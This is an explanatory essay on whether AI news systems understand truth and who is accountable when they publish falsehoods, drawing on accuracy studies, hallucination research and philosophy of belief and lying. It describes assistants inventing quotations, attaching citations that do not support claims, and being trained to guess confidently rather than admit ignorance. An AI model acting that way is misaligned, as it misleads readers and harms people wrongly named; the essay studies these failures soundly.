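# Whether AI news systems understand truth, and who answers when they deceive

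## What is an AI news system, and what would count as deception?

An AI news system is a language model, together with the software and people around it, that writes news, summarises it or answers questions about it. A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text which words tend to follow others, and uses those patterns to write new text in reply to a request. Publishers and technology companies now use these models at almost every stage of news work. Some of the resulting items reach readers before any human has seen them, and some of those are false.

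When a newspaper prints a falsehood, we can ask whether the reporter believed the story and whether anyone meant to mislead. It isn't clear that those questions have answers when a language model generates the falsehood, which makes it harder to say what went wrong and whom to blame.

In an invented example, an automated outlet wrongly reports that a small town has suspended its treasurer, Ana Reyes, over missing funds. A neighbouring town had suspended its own treasurer, and the outlet's software merged the two towns' stories. The report cites a newspaper article that never mentions Reyes.

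### Three kinds of system

Many newsrooms use language models as drafting tools. A journalist supplies notes or a finished story, and the model returns a draft, a summary or a set of headlines. *AI Assisted Integrated Newsrooms*, a paper in a journal for television engineers, lists uses such as taking in raw material, shaping stories, fact-checking and writing local headlines, and presents the tools as an aid to editors' judgement. Publishers disagreed early about how far to go. Nieman Lab (2024) reported that Wired promised never to publish text that AI had written or edited, while Newsweek wanted its newsroom to take up the tools quickly. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that an average of 20% of people across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week.

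Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity answer questions about the news, and search engines put similar summaries above their links. Typically, the software searches the web and the model writes an answer from the results. The publishers whose articles are used have no role in writing the answer. According to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026), 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news audiences used chatbots for news, up three points from a year earlier, and 16% of those under 35 did.

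Some outlets hand the whole job to software agents, which are language models that can take actions over many steps, such as searching, opening documents and posting pages. Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* describes five outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use agents to report, edit and publish. Such outlets can be fast. Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* recounts how RuntimeWire, an AI-driven site, beat the human technology press to a major scoop in 2026.

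Some automated outlets don't admit that they are automated. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*, from a network of investigative reporters, describes a company that bought dozens of real news publications and then ran thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, many with made-up credentials. The company later admitted that none of the bylines belonged to real people. This looks like ordinary human deception about authorship, which we can object to without a theory of machine minds. The Reyes item is a harder case because nobody at the outlet meant to deceive anyone.

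### How an item gets made, and where it goes wrong

The details differ between outlets, but an item usually passes through gathering, selection, drafting, automated checks and publication.

Suppose the outlet's software gathers council minutes, press releases and other publishers' articles from around the county, including minutes that name Reyes as treasurer and a newspaper article about the suspension next door. A selection program then ranks the material by likely interest and groups documents that seem to concern the same event. It groups these two because they share a county, a job title and some vocabulary about audits. In this version of the story, that grouping is the decisive mistake, and it happens before the model starts writing.

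The model next receives the grouped documents with an instruction to write a short news item and cite a source. Its draft attaches Reyes's name to the suspension and links to the newspaper article. A checking program, which may be another language model, confirms that the link opens and that the name "Reyes" appears somewhere in the gathered material. A stricter check of whether the linked article supports the sentence would have caught the error. The software publishes the item, and an assistant searching the web may then use it as a source.

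In a conventional newsroom, an editor normally reviews a draft before readers see it. An AI assistant selects what to include only when somebody asks a question, and only that person receives the answer, so a neighbour who knows better might never see it.

Real systems go wrong in all these places. The fullest collection of cases comes from EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded assistants' answers to news questions. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.)

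Sometimes the source itself is bad. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relayed a satirical Radio France segment as if it were reporting. Deliberate falsehoods enter answers the same way. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims then spreading online. The chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time.

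An AI news system can cite a reliable source and still misreport it. According to a White House document, the United States had imposed tariffs on Canada and Mexico to punish them for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Gemini's answer cited the document but described the tariffs as applying to "fentanyl-related items". Much smaller misreadings can also matter. In one ChatGPT answer, Merseyside Police reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but in the cited BBC story the new investigation took place during his appeal. The BBC journalist who graded the answer thought the error was unfair enough to the police to prompt an editorial complaint.

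Merging, the Reyes error, is common with developing stories. Analysts at the Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combine articles from different dates into one misleading narrative. Assistants can also merge places. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion catalogue of failures, includes a ChatGPT answer that confused the Gulf of Mexico with the Persian Gulf.

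AI news systems also sometimes invent details. When BBC staff asked Perplexity why Birmingham's bin workers were on strike, the answer included quotations from a trade union and the city council that the graders could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else. Researchers usually call such inventions hallucinations. The Toolkit has a separate category for sources that do not contain or support the claim they accompany, such as the link under the Reyes item. In one real case, an answer naming the late Pope Francis as the current pope linked to Wikipedia's page about Yle.

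### Why training can reward guessing

An editor who could not tell which town had suspended its treasurer would hold the story or say the matter was unclear. Language models can also do this, but they often don't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to how developers score the models.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average. Any guess with a chance above zero scores better on average than admitting ignorance, so a developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests is tuning it to guess. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit.

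OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) has a striking comparison of two of the company's own models on a test of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

When only right answers count, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the other model, but a newspaper would prefer the other model because o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

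Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering scores an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, and the guess with a 10% chance of being right, which used to earn an average of 0.1 points, now loses an average of 8.

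Human ratings add to the pressure from test scores. Developers train models on these ratings, usually through a second model that predicts what raters will like. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance.

Errors also have an earlier origin, in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Here Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound. Imagine using the model as a judge that sorts statements into valid ones and errors, according to how probable it makes them. Then

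$$\text{generation error} \geq 2 \times \text{sorting error} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text. For something like a birthday there are hundreds of wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is tiny, and they argue that δ is normally small after pretraining. What remains is that a model which cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also generate false ones, even if its training text contained no errors. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts about small-town treasurers are presumably a lot like birthdays: there's no pattern to them, and few documents mention them.

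Search helps because the model no longer has to rely on what it learned in training. But the scoring argument still applies when a search finds no clear answer. NewsGuard's figures, which the EBU and BBC quote, fit this. Chatbots declined to answer 31% of its test questions in August 2024 and none a year later, by which time they had begun using live web search. In the broadcasters' own study, assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

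None of this shows how many false news items come from guessing. The error in the Reyes item may have come more from a clumsy grouping program than from the model's training. Still, the scoring argument could explain why the draft included no warning of doubt about the two towns, without assuming that the model intended to mislead anyone.

### How often assistants get the news wrong

In the EBU and BBC study, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Graders assessed 2,709 answers, which four assistants had produced in 14 languages in May and June 2025. The 45% figure covers more than false answers. Sourcing was the largest problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems of accuracy and 14% lacked needed context. Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, against 30–37% for the other three assistants.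 Readers put a lot of weight on quotations, and of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote, 12% had a significant problem with its accuracy.

These results may overstate or understate how often assistants fail. The graders worked for broadcasters, which have a stake in how assistants treat their material, and the prompts asked the assistants to use those broadcasters' sources where possible, which probably created extra chances to fail on sourcing. But several of the questions were very easy ("Who is the Pope?"). The assistants were also the free versions from mid-2025, which are now well behind. Among the answers the BBC tested, the share with significant issues had already fallen from 51% in its first test, in December 2024, to 37% in this one, though the samples were small and the product versions differed.

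In *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No 2026 round seems to have appeared. Other groups have published newer tests, whose results look very inconsistent because the tests measured different things.

The most favorable results come from Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over two weeks in February 2026, they gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from that day's BBC reporting in six regional services. The questions asked for details such as exact figures, names and times. The top three systems answered between 93.7% and 95.6% correctly, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*. When the chatbots had to answer without options, the best systems' accuracy fell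 by 11–13%. These free answers are surely the better guide, since people reading the news don't choose from a list that includes the correct answer.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports one of the higher error rates. It describes a study in which the firm Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about politics, health and foreign affairs. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, though a single answer can contain a dozen claims. NewsGuard's 28% comes from an even harder test, because its analysts chose claims they already knew to be false.

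So a current assistant probably gets a single, clearly reported fact right about nine times in ten, or slightly less, and does much worse with longer answers on contested subjects. These figures are all for assistants. An agent-run outlet uses the same sort of model but chooses its own stories and may run extra checks, so its error rate could be lower or higher.

### Accuracy, honesty, lying and deception

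A statement is accurate if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. It can easily be one without the other. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner wants to mislead his guards about where a comrade is hiding, so he sends them to the cemetery, where the comrade happens to be. The prisoner's statement is accurate, but he has still lied because he believed it was false.

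Under the traditional definition, someone lies when they make a statement to another person that they believe is false and intend that person to believe. The statement doesn't have to actually be false, and nobody has to believe it. Writing for the general public counts as addressing someone, so a person can lie by publishing a report. A person can also lie through a machine, for instance by typing false answers into a cash machine. An owner who had software publish a story that the owner believed was false would be lying in the ordinary sense.

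On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief. Unlike lying, deception has to succeed, but it doesn't require a false statement. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. If John concludes that she hasn't seen him, Mary has deceived him without lying. A news system could in principle deceive readers in the same way, using only accurate sentences.

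Both definitions require states of mind. Alternatives that require less include functional deception (behaviour that systematically induces false beliefs and serves some goal, intended or not) and Harry Frankfurt's "bullshit" (speech produced without concern for whether it is true).

The Reyes item is inaccurate either way. Whether it is dishonest depends on whether the system has beliefs that the item could fail to match, and whether it is deceptive in the traditional sense depends on whether anyone or anything intended to mislead readers. If a tired junior reporter had mixed up the two towns, most people would call it an honest mistake, though the citation would make them less forgiving. A reporter who cites an article that never mentions Reyes either hasn't read it or is bluffing, and readers take the link as a sign that someone has checked. A language model might instead have added the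 link simply because links tend to follow sentences like that one.

### Causing harm and answering for it

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things, and much of the argument about AI and blame runs them together.

Asking who is responsible can mean asking only what caused the harm. Storms cause harm, but nobody holds them to account. The outlet's software clearly helped cause what happened to Reyes, but that alone doesn't settle who, if anyone, is to blame.

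Someone is answerable for an action if others can reasonably demand their reasons for it. Reyes could reasonably ask the outlet's owner why no human reads items that accuse a named person of wrongdoing. Someone is accountable if they can also fairly be blamed or penalized. The owner might be answerable but not accountable if a person did review such items and an unforeseeable fault caused this one to bypass the review. Wanting to save money would also answer Reyes's question, but it would be a worse reason.

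Liability is a legal duty to stop, correct or pay for a harm. It need not imply moral blame, since the law sometimes makes a company pay for damage its product caused even though the company took all reasonable care. Someone can also behave badly without being legally liable.

The public doesn't make these distinctions very carefully. In BBC research that the EBU and BBC cite, 42% of adults said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors, and audiences held both the AI provider and the news brand responsible. This suggests that readers would partly blame the linked newspaper for the Reyes item, even though it reported the other town's suspension correctly and did not mention her.

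## Does a language model understand what it reports?

The Reyes item was false, but we can't tell from that whether the system that wrote it understood anything about truth. People who argue about this often mean different things by "understand".

People who ask whether an AI news system understands what it reports may be asking whether it grasps what a sentence says. Someone who reads "The town has suspended its treasurer" in a language they know takes in something about a town and an official, while someone who copies the sentence out in an unfamiliar alphabet doesn't. They may instead be asking whether the system's sentences track the facts, meaning they are usually true and would usually have been different if the facts had been different. Or they may be asking whether the system treats truth as a standard, so that it recognizes that its own statements can be wrong and changes them for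 that reason.

A system could have one of these without the others. A clock tracks the time without understanding anything, and a gossip can understand a rumour without caring whether it is true. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, suggests that language models might be like reliable clocks. He borrows a distinction between informants, who tell us things, and indicators, from which we can work things out.

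Getting roughly nine in ten clearly reported facts right is evidence that an assistant tracks the truth, which may be all a reader wants. Blame requires more than tracking, because we normally blame people for a falsehood when they understood what they were saying and could have taken more care.

### The Chinese room and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that a computer could produce perfect sentences without understanding any of them. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle, who reads no Chinese, looks up the shapes of the characters in the rulebook and passes back whichever characters it prescribes. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Since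 he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

Many critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand. This answer isn't decisive either, because it assumes that the man would notice any understanding the memorized rules produced.

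The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in 2020. They imagined two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable, which a very clever octopus taps. The octopus knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and gradually learns to predict one speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts writing the replies itself. It manages small talk well, but then a bear attacks the other speaker, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and it has nothing useful to offer.

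Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They argue that a system that receives only the expressions has no way to learn what speakers intend by them.

Part of this argument is out of date. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, since people have written a great deal about both, and many models now learn from images as well as text. But in Bender and Koller's view, an octopus that had intercepted enough messages to give good advice would still be working from patterns in the messages. The model behind the Reyes item would be in the same position with words like "audit" and "suspended".

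### Libraries, librarians and the whole hog

One reply is that a word can be about something even if the speaker has had no contact with it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student called Luke, who has read the same sentence in an article and heard nothing else about Peano, texts it to a friend. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. On this view, called externalism, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still mean elms when they say "elm".

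A language model trained on the same article is arguably in Luke's position, since its words have a history that the ants' tracks lack. This depends on whether the model belongs to our linguistic community, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. Even if its words refer, the model itself might not be referring to anything.

The 2025 paper *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* objects that Saul Kripke, one of externalism's founders, also required someone who picks up a name to intend to use it as earlier speakers did. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two replies. Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp rejects the requirement, arguing that people can pass on a name by mechanical repetition.

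The externalists seem right that the Reyes item is about Reyes, which is why it can damage her reputation. But if referring is as easy as they think, it shows very little about understanding. Luke's text, for example, is about Peano even though Luke understands almost nothing of what he is saying.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether a model merely passes on what people wrote, as a library does, or has beliefs and aims of its own, as a librarian does. A photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare because the original did, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. New sentences seem harder to explain this way, so the paper describes a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with names drawn at random from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564".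 This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it before, but it has meaning because the words come from meaningful text and the program reliably preserves the original sentence's grammar.

The Reyes error was similar. The outlet's software took a true report about one treasurer and put another treasurer's name into it. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, the result can be a meaningful falsehood about the second treasurer even if nothing in the system understood it.

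They think the library view has more trouble explaining how a model can invent a name for something it has just made, such as part of a picture drawn with keyboard characters. No earlier text used the name for that thing, so the model has no reference to inherit. A simpler explanation would be that the model intended to name it. Interpretationism holds that having beliefs and intentions just means behaving in a way that those beliefs and intentions explain well. Anyone who finds this plausible should count these cases as evidence that models have both. News writing gives less evidence of this kind, since Reyes already had a name.

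In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the far stronger claim that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of Spain and it answers "Madrid", they say, it has understood a question and answered it. They take answering as good evidence of knowledge, which involves belief, and actions as evidence of goals. They give little weight to the Chinese room and octopus thought experiments, which they regard as odd little stories set against billions of real conversations. When we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. In the same way, they argue, the bare possibility of a machine that talks without understanding doesn't cancel the evidence that ChatGPT understands.

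This relies on people being very good at telling what has a mind. Cappelen and Dever think we almost never get it wrong, but that record comes from a time when only people could hold a conversation. In the 1960s, some users of ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own statements back into questions, believed it understood them. Language models are a harder case because they are trained to reproduce the kind of text from which we would normally infer a mind, which makes that text weaker evidence of one.

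They argue more convincingly that mistakes don't show the absence of a mind. Children make things up, and adults remember events that never happened. So we can't tell from the Reyes error whether the model understood what it wrote.

### Davidson and the possibility of error

Even if a model understands its sentences, it might not treat truth as a standard. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982) that nothing can have beliefs without understanding that it might be mistaken.

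To believe something is to take it to be true. According to Davidson, a creature can do this only if it understands that it may be wrong. It must therefore distinguish how it takes things to be from how they are, which requires the concept of belief. In his example, a man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. He is surprised, not merely startled, because he notices that his earlier belief was wrong. Davidson added that only creatures who interpret one another's speech can make this distinction, which implies that dogs have no beliefs.

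Many philosophers take that as a reason to reject the argument. A dog that stops digging when it finds no bone seems to have stopped believing the bone is there without thinking about its own beliefs. But even if belief requires less than Davidson thought, the ability he described matters a lot in a newsroom, where editors use it when they hold a story because it may be wrong.

A system can make errors without understanding that it may be wrong. Millière and Buckner use a frog whose brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees to explain why it is hard to say what counts as an error. If the response stood for whatever triggered it, it would stand for "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. To call the response to a bee a mistake, we need to say what the response is for, and we can do that by appealing to evolution. Training might play the same role for language models. When human raters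 prefer accurate answers, training can favour internal states because they help the model represent the world accurately, and those states can then fail to do so. But neither the frog nor the model needs to know that it has failed.

Cappelen and Dever think critics set too high a standard for understanding truth. On one popular theory, having the concept of truth takes little more than recognizing that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, which ChatGPT can easily do. They also argue that ChatGPT aims at truth because most of the people who wrote its training text did. Emma Borg, whom they quote, thinks the standard for its output is plausibility rather than truth. Both descriptions partly fit the tests Kalai and colleagues examined, which reward right answers but also reward a plausible guess over an admission of ignorance.

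We can test Davidson's idea on a system that corrects its own drafts. Suppose the outlet adds a second pass, in which a model compares each sentence of a draft with the article it cites. The model finds that the article names a different town and treasurer, and it removes Reyes from the draft. Does the system understand that it could be wrong?

A spelling checker also corrects drafts, and nobody thinks it understands them. The second pass is more impressive because the model has to work out whether one passage supports another. But it is still comparing two texts, whereas Davidson's contrast is between what someone thinks and how things are. Suppose the newspaper itself had wrongly named Reyes. A system that checked only for agreement with the source would let the item through, while one that checked for truth would have reason to look further if, say, the council's minutes showed Reyes presenting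 the accounts the following week. If that system discovered that it had merged two towns, it would also recheck other items that relied on the same grouping.

Language models can do at least some of the updating that Murray Shanahan thinks belief requires. He holds that nothing counts as a belief about the world unless its holder can update it appropriately on evidence from the world. Cappelen and Dever respond to him with a conversation about a bag of 1,000 marbles, 999 large and red and one small and blue. ChatGPT put the chance that a randomly drawn marble was red at 99.9%, then cut it to 0% on learning that the marble was small. Cappelen and Dever also point out that plenty of people update badly and still have beliefs.

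The marble example shows that a model can revise an answer when the evidence changes. Davidson would also require the model to recognize the old answer as its own false belief. Whether it has any beliefs depends on what a belief is. A system that traces a mistake through its other work at least behaves more like the careful editor than a system that only deletes a name.

### Telling belief from fact

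Anyone who treats truth as a standard should be able to distinguish what a person believes from what is true. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and others tested 24 language models on this with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The user has already given the answer, 10%, but the model asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth.

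Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that newer models (GPT-4o and those released after it) judged whether statements were true with about 91% accuracy. Yet they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. For older models the figure was 38.6%. When the belief was somebody else's ("Mary believes that..."), the drop was 1.6% for newer models and 15.5% for older ones.

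The results about Mary matter more for news, because reporters write far more about what officials and witnesses believe than about what the reader believes. The results also make the other failure puzzling, since a model that couldn't represent false beliefs at all should do badly with Mary's too.

Nguyen and Salim (2026) offer an explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*. They took 1,000 statements from KaBLE, half of them false, and put each into the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The options were yes, no and undeterminable, and the right answer was always yes. They then replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions and tested ten models on all the questions.

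With "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the claim was true than when it was false. With "vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "seriously doubt", they were right 14 points more often when the claim was false. The five largest models did well on false claims when the user was 0% to 80% confident, but their accuracy fell by 18–48 points when the user was 100% confident.

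The models' written reasoning suggests why they went wrong. In 43% of sampled answers, the model had checked whether the claim was true, though nobody had asked it to. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. Nguyen and Salim then added a sentence telling the model either to check the facts or not to check them. The table gives the share of right answers when the claim was false.

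| Expression | No instruction | Told to fact-check | Told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Nguyen and Salim use the term "task confusion" because the models could often do what the question required but answered a different question. When they reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the words of the claim while it answered, the model acknowledged 71% of false beliefs instead of 59% and became only slightly worse at judging whether claims were true. The same change did little for most of the other models.

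This is good evidence against the claim that language models can't separate belief from fact, but weaker evidence that they do so reliably. Even when told not to check facts, the models failed to acknowledge about a fifth of the false beliefs in the table's first row, and a person who understood the question wouldn't usually need that instruction. The models also differed widely. With "believe", Gemma 3 27B acknowledged 97% of false beliefs, while the newer Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B acknowledged only 33%. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

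*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) examines the inner workings of some smaller models. A short text gives the colour Anna thinks a cup is and the colour it really is, and the model has to complete "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or simply "The cup is". After a few worked examples, models that had struggled to give the real colour could give both. According to the paper, belief and reality share one internal slot for the colour, and the model keeps them apart by how it routes information. If larger models work the same way, they may easily turn "Police say the man fell" into "The man fell".

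### News as testimony

News is hard for a language model because it can learn of events that happened after its training only through documents that the software retrieves. Outdated information from training can also cause errors, as when an assistant named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death. The accuracy of a report on recent events therefore depends on what the search finds and how the model reads it.

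Editors, like language models, rely on other people's reports for nearly all the events they publish. The editor of a county newspaper probably wasn't at the council meeting, and relies on a reporter who may have relied on the clerk. Cappelen and Dever argue that being told something is a way of encountering a fact, and that someone who doubts one report can check it against another. They add that nobody can step outside all their evidence and compare it with the world.

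Checking reports against each other works only if the reports are independent. If four other sites copied the Reyes item, a system that counted agreeing sources would rate the item as more likely to be true with each copy, even though they all repeated one mistake. A good editor asks how each source got its information. She can call the clerk or send someone to look at the records, and she remembers which sources have been unreliable before.

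Most of this means seeking better testimony, and software can do some of it too. An agent could fetch the neighbouring town's minutes, email the clerk and hold the item until a reply came. One email to either clerk would probably have kept Reyes out of the story. If an outlet hasn't set up its system to make such checks, the system may be worse informed than an editor would be, but that has more to do with how the outlet works than with whether a machine can understand truth.

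## Does a language model have beliefs?

A liar says something they believe is false, so if the system behind the Reyes item had no beliefs about Ana Reyes, it can't have lied about her. It can't have made an honest mistake either, because that requires believing the false statement, so the item would be more like a misprint.

Cappelen and Dever's quick answer was that ChatGPT knows things, so it must have beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues find such arguments too simple. Tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife, and a model might likewise carry information without knowing anything.

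Philosophers disagree about what a belief requires beyond information. Some look for a representation inside the model that has the right effects. Others consider what the model does or would do, and whether beliefs explain that behavior well. Others think that beliefs must be subject to a standard of truth, which a program that predicts text might not have.

### Representations inside the model

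On a representational account, believing that a town has suspended its treasurer means having an internal state that represents this and helps produce what one says and does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on such states and argue that language models meet them all. The state must carry information about the world and affect the system's behaviour. Reasoning with it must follow familiar patterns, and its structure must mirror the structure of what it represents. It must also come from a process of selection, such as evolution or, arguably, training.

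Most of the evidence offered for beliefs in language models comes from researchers who read a model's internal activity. In one case, a model had been trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, yet researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its internal states with an error rate of 1.7%.

Newer evidence also suggests that such states affect behaviour. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models questions along with false hints, such as that an encyclopedia lists New York as the capital of France. They could steer a model to a given answer 66.7% to 85.4% of the time by strengthening its internal representation of that answer. But they count a representation as a belief if it guides the answer, whether or not the model takes it to be true. This sense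 of "belief" is too weak for deciding whether somebody lied, because an employee who repeats her boss's mistake to keep him happy is also guided by a representation of his view, even though she doesn't believe it.

Goldstein and Levinstein don't think representations are enough either. Beliefs are supposed to combine with desires to produce action, so they also ask whether chatbots have stable dispositions to act. They find the behavior of models in games the most suggestive evidence, because the models seem to form and follow plans, but they consider it inconclusive. They also mention, but don't pursue, the possibility that models are so unlike other minds that there is no fact about whether our concept of belief applies to them.

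If they are right, the outlet's model could represent the suspension in the neighbouring town without believing anything about it. Novelists do something similar when they represent events in detail without believing that those events happened.

### What the model would do

On another kind of account, the inner workings don't matter. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert just means tending to act, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever is going on in the brain. In the same way, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous just means having enough of the tendencies that go with that belief, such as saying so if asked, refusing to wear them, feeling revolted on seeing them and thinking a little less of a friend who buys a pair.

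Some of the tendencies involve conscious experience, so Schwitzgebel thinks that a system with no experiences could at best be an in-between case. He doesn't want every conversation about chatbots to wait for a theory of consciousness, and he proposes the term "belief*" for belief with the conscious part left out. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it

- consistently says so when asked,
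- often brings it up or relies on it when it bears on something else,
- rarely denies it, denies what plainly follows from it or professes ignorance,
- draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter to what it is writing, and
- keeps doing all this unless it meets new evidence.

Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 did well on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but failed in many other areas. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and corrected its answer to cobalt. He doubts that a model like this had any belief* about this. He draws no sharp line between having a belief* and lacking one, and recommends attributing a belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand.

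To apply the test to the Reyes item, suppose someone had asked the model, just after it wrote the draft, whether the town needed an acting treasurer and whether Reyes could still sign cheques. If it answered as though she had been suspended, it would have had at least a short-lived belief* that she had been, and the item would have matched that belief*. If it answered that Reyes was at work as usual, the sentence in the draft would seem to have had no effect on the model's later answers.

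The false claim in the item could match the model's beliefs* while the citation conflicts with them. The newspaper article was among the documents the model received, and a current model would probably have answered correctly if asked which town the article was about. If so, the model believed* that the article was about the neighbouring town but cited it to support a claim about Reyes.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers similarly says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists define belief itself in almost the same words, but Chalmers uses them to define only quasi-belief, and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

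Both terms are useful to an editor, who mainly wants to know what a system will write next. They are less useful for deciding whether it lied. If lying requires real belief, a system that contradicts a quasi-belief has told a quasi-lie, and we would still have to decide how much that matters.

### Does a belief have to aim at truth?

Other philosophers would say that these accounts leave out the most important thing about belief, which is that truth is its standard of correctness. If I imagine that I'm the head chef at a French restaurant, I'm not making a mistake, but if I believe it, my belief is defective because it is false, even if it makes me more confident. Hofweber and colleagues explain why a language model's internal states might have a different standard of correctness.

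During pretraining, a model's internal states are working properly if they help it predict text. They may represent the world, even in detail, because that is an efficient way to predict text. But if a simpler, false picture of the world predicted the text better, the states would be working properly when they represented the false picture. For example, if everyone who wrote about a town repeated the same false rumour, a model that represented the rumour as fact could predict their writing very well. Nothing would have gone wrong by the standard of its training, so on this argument its states aren't beliefs.

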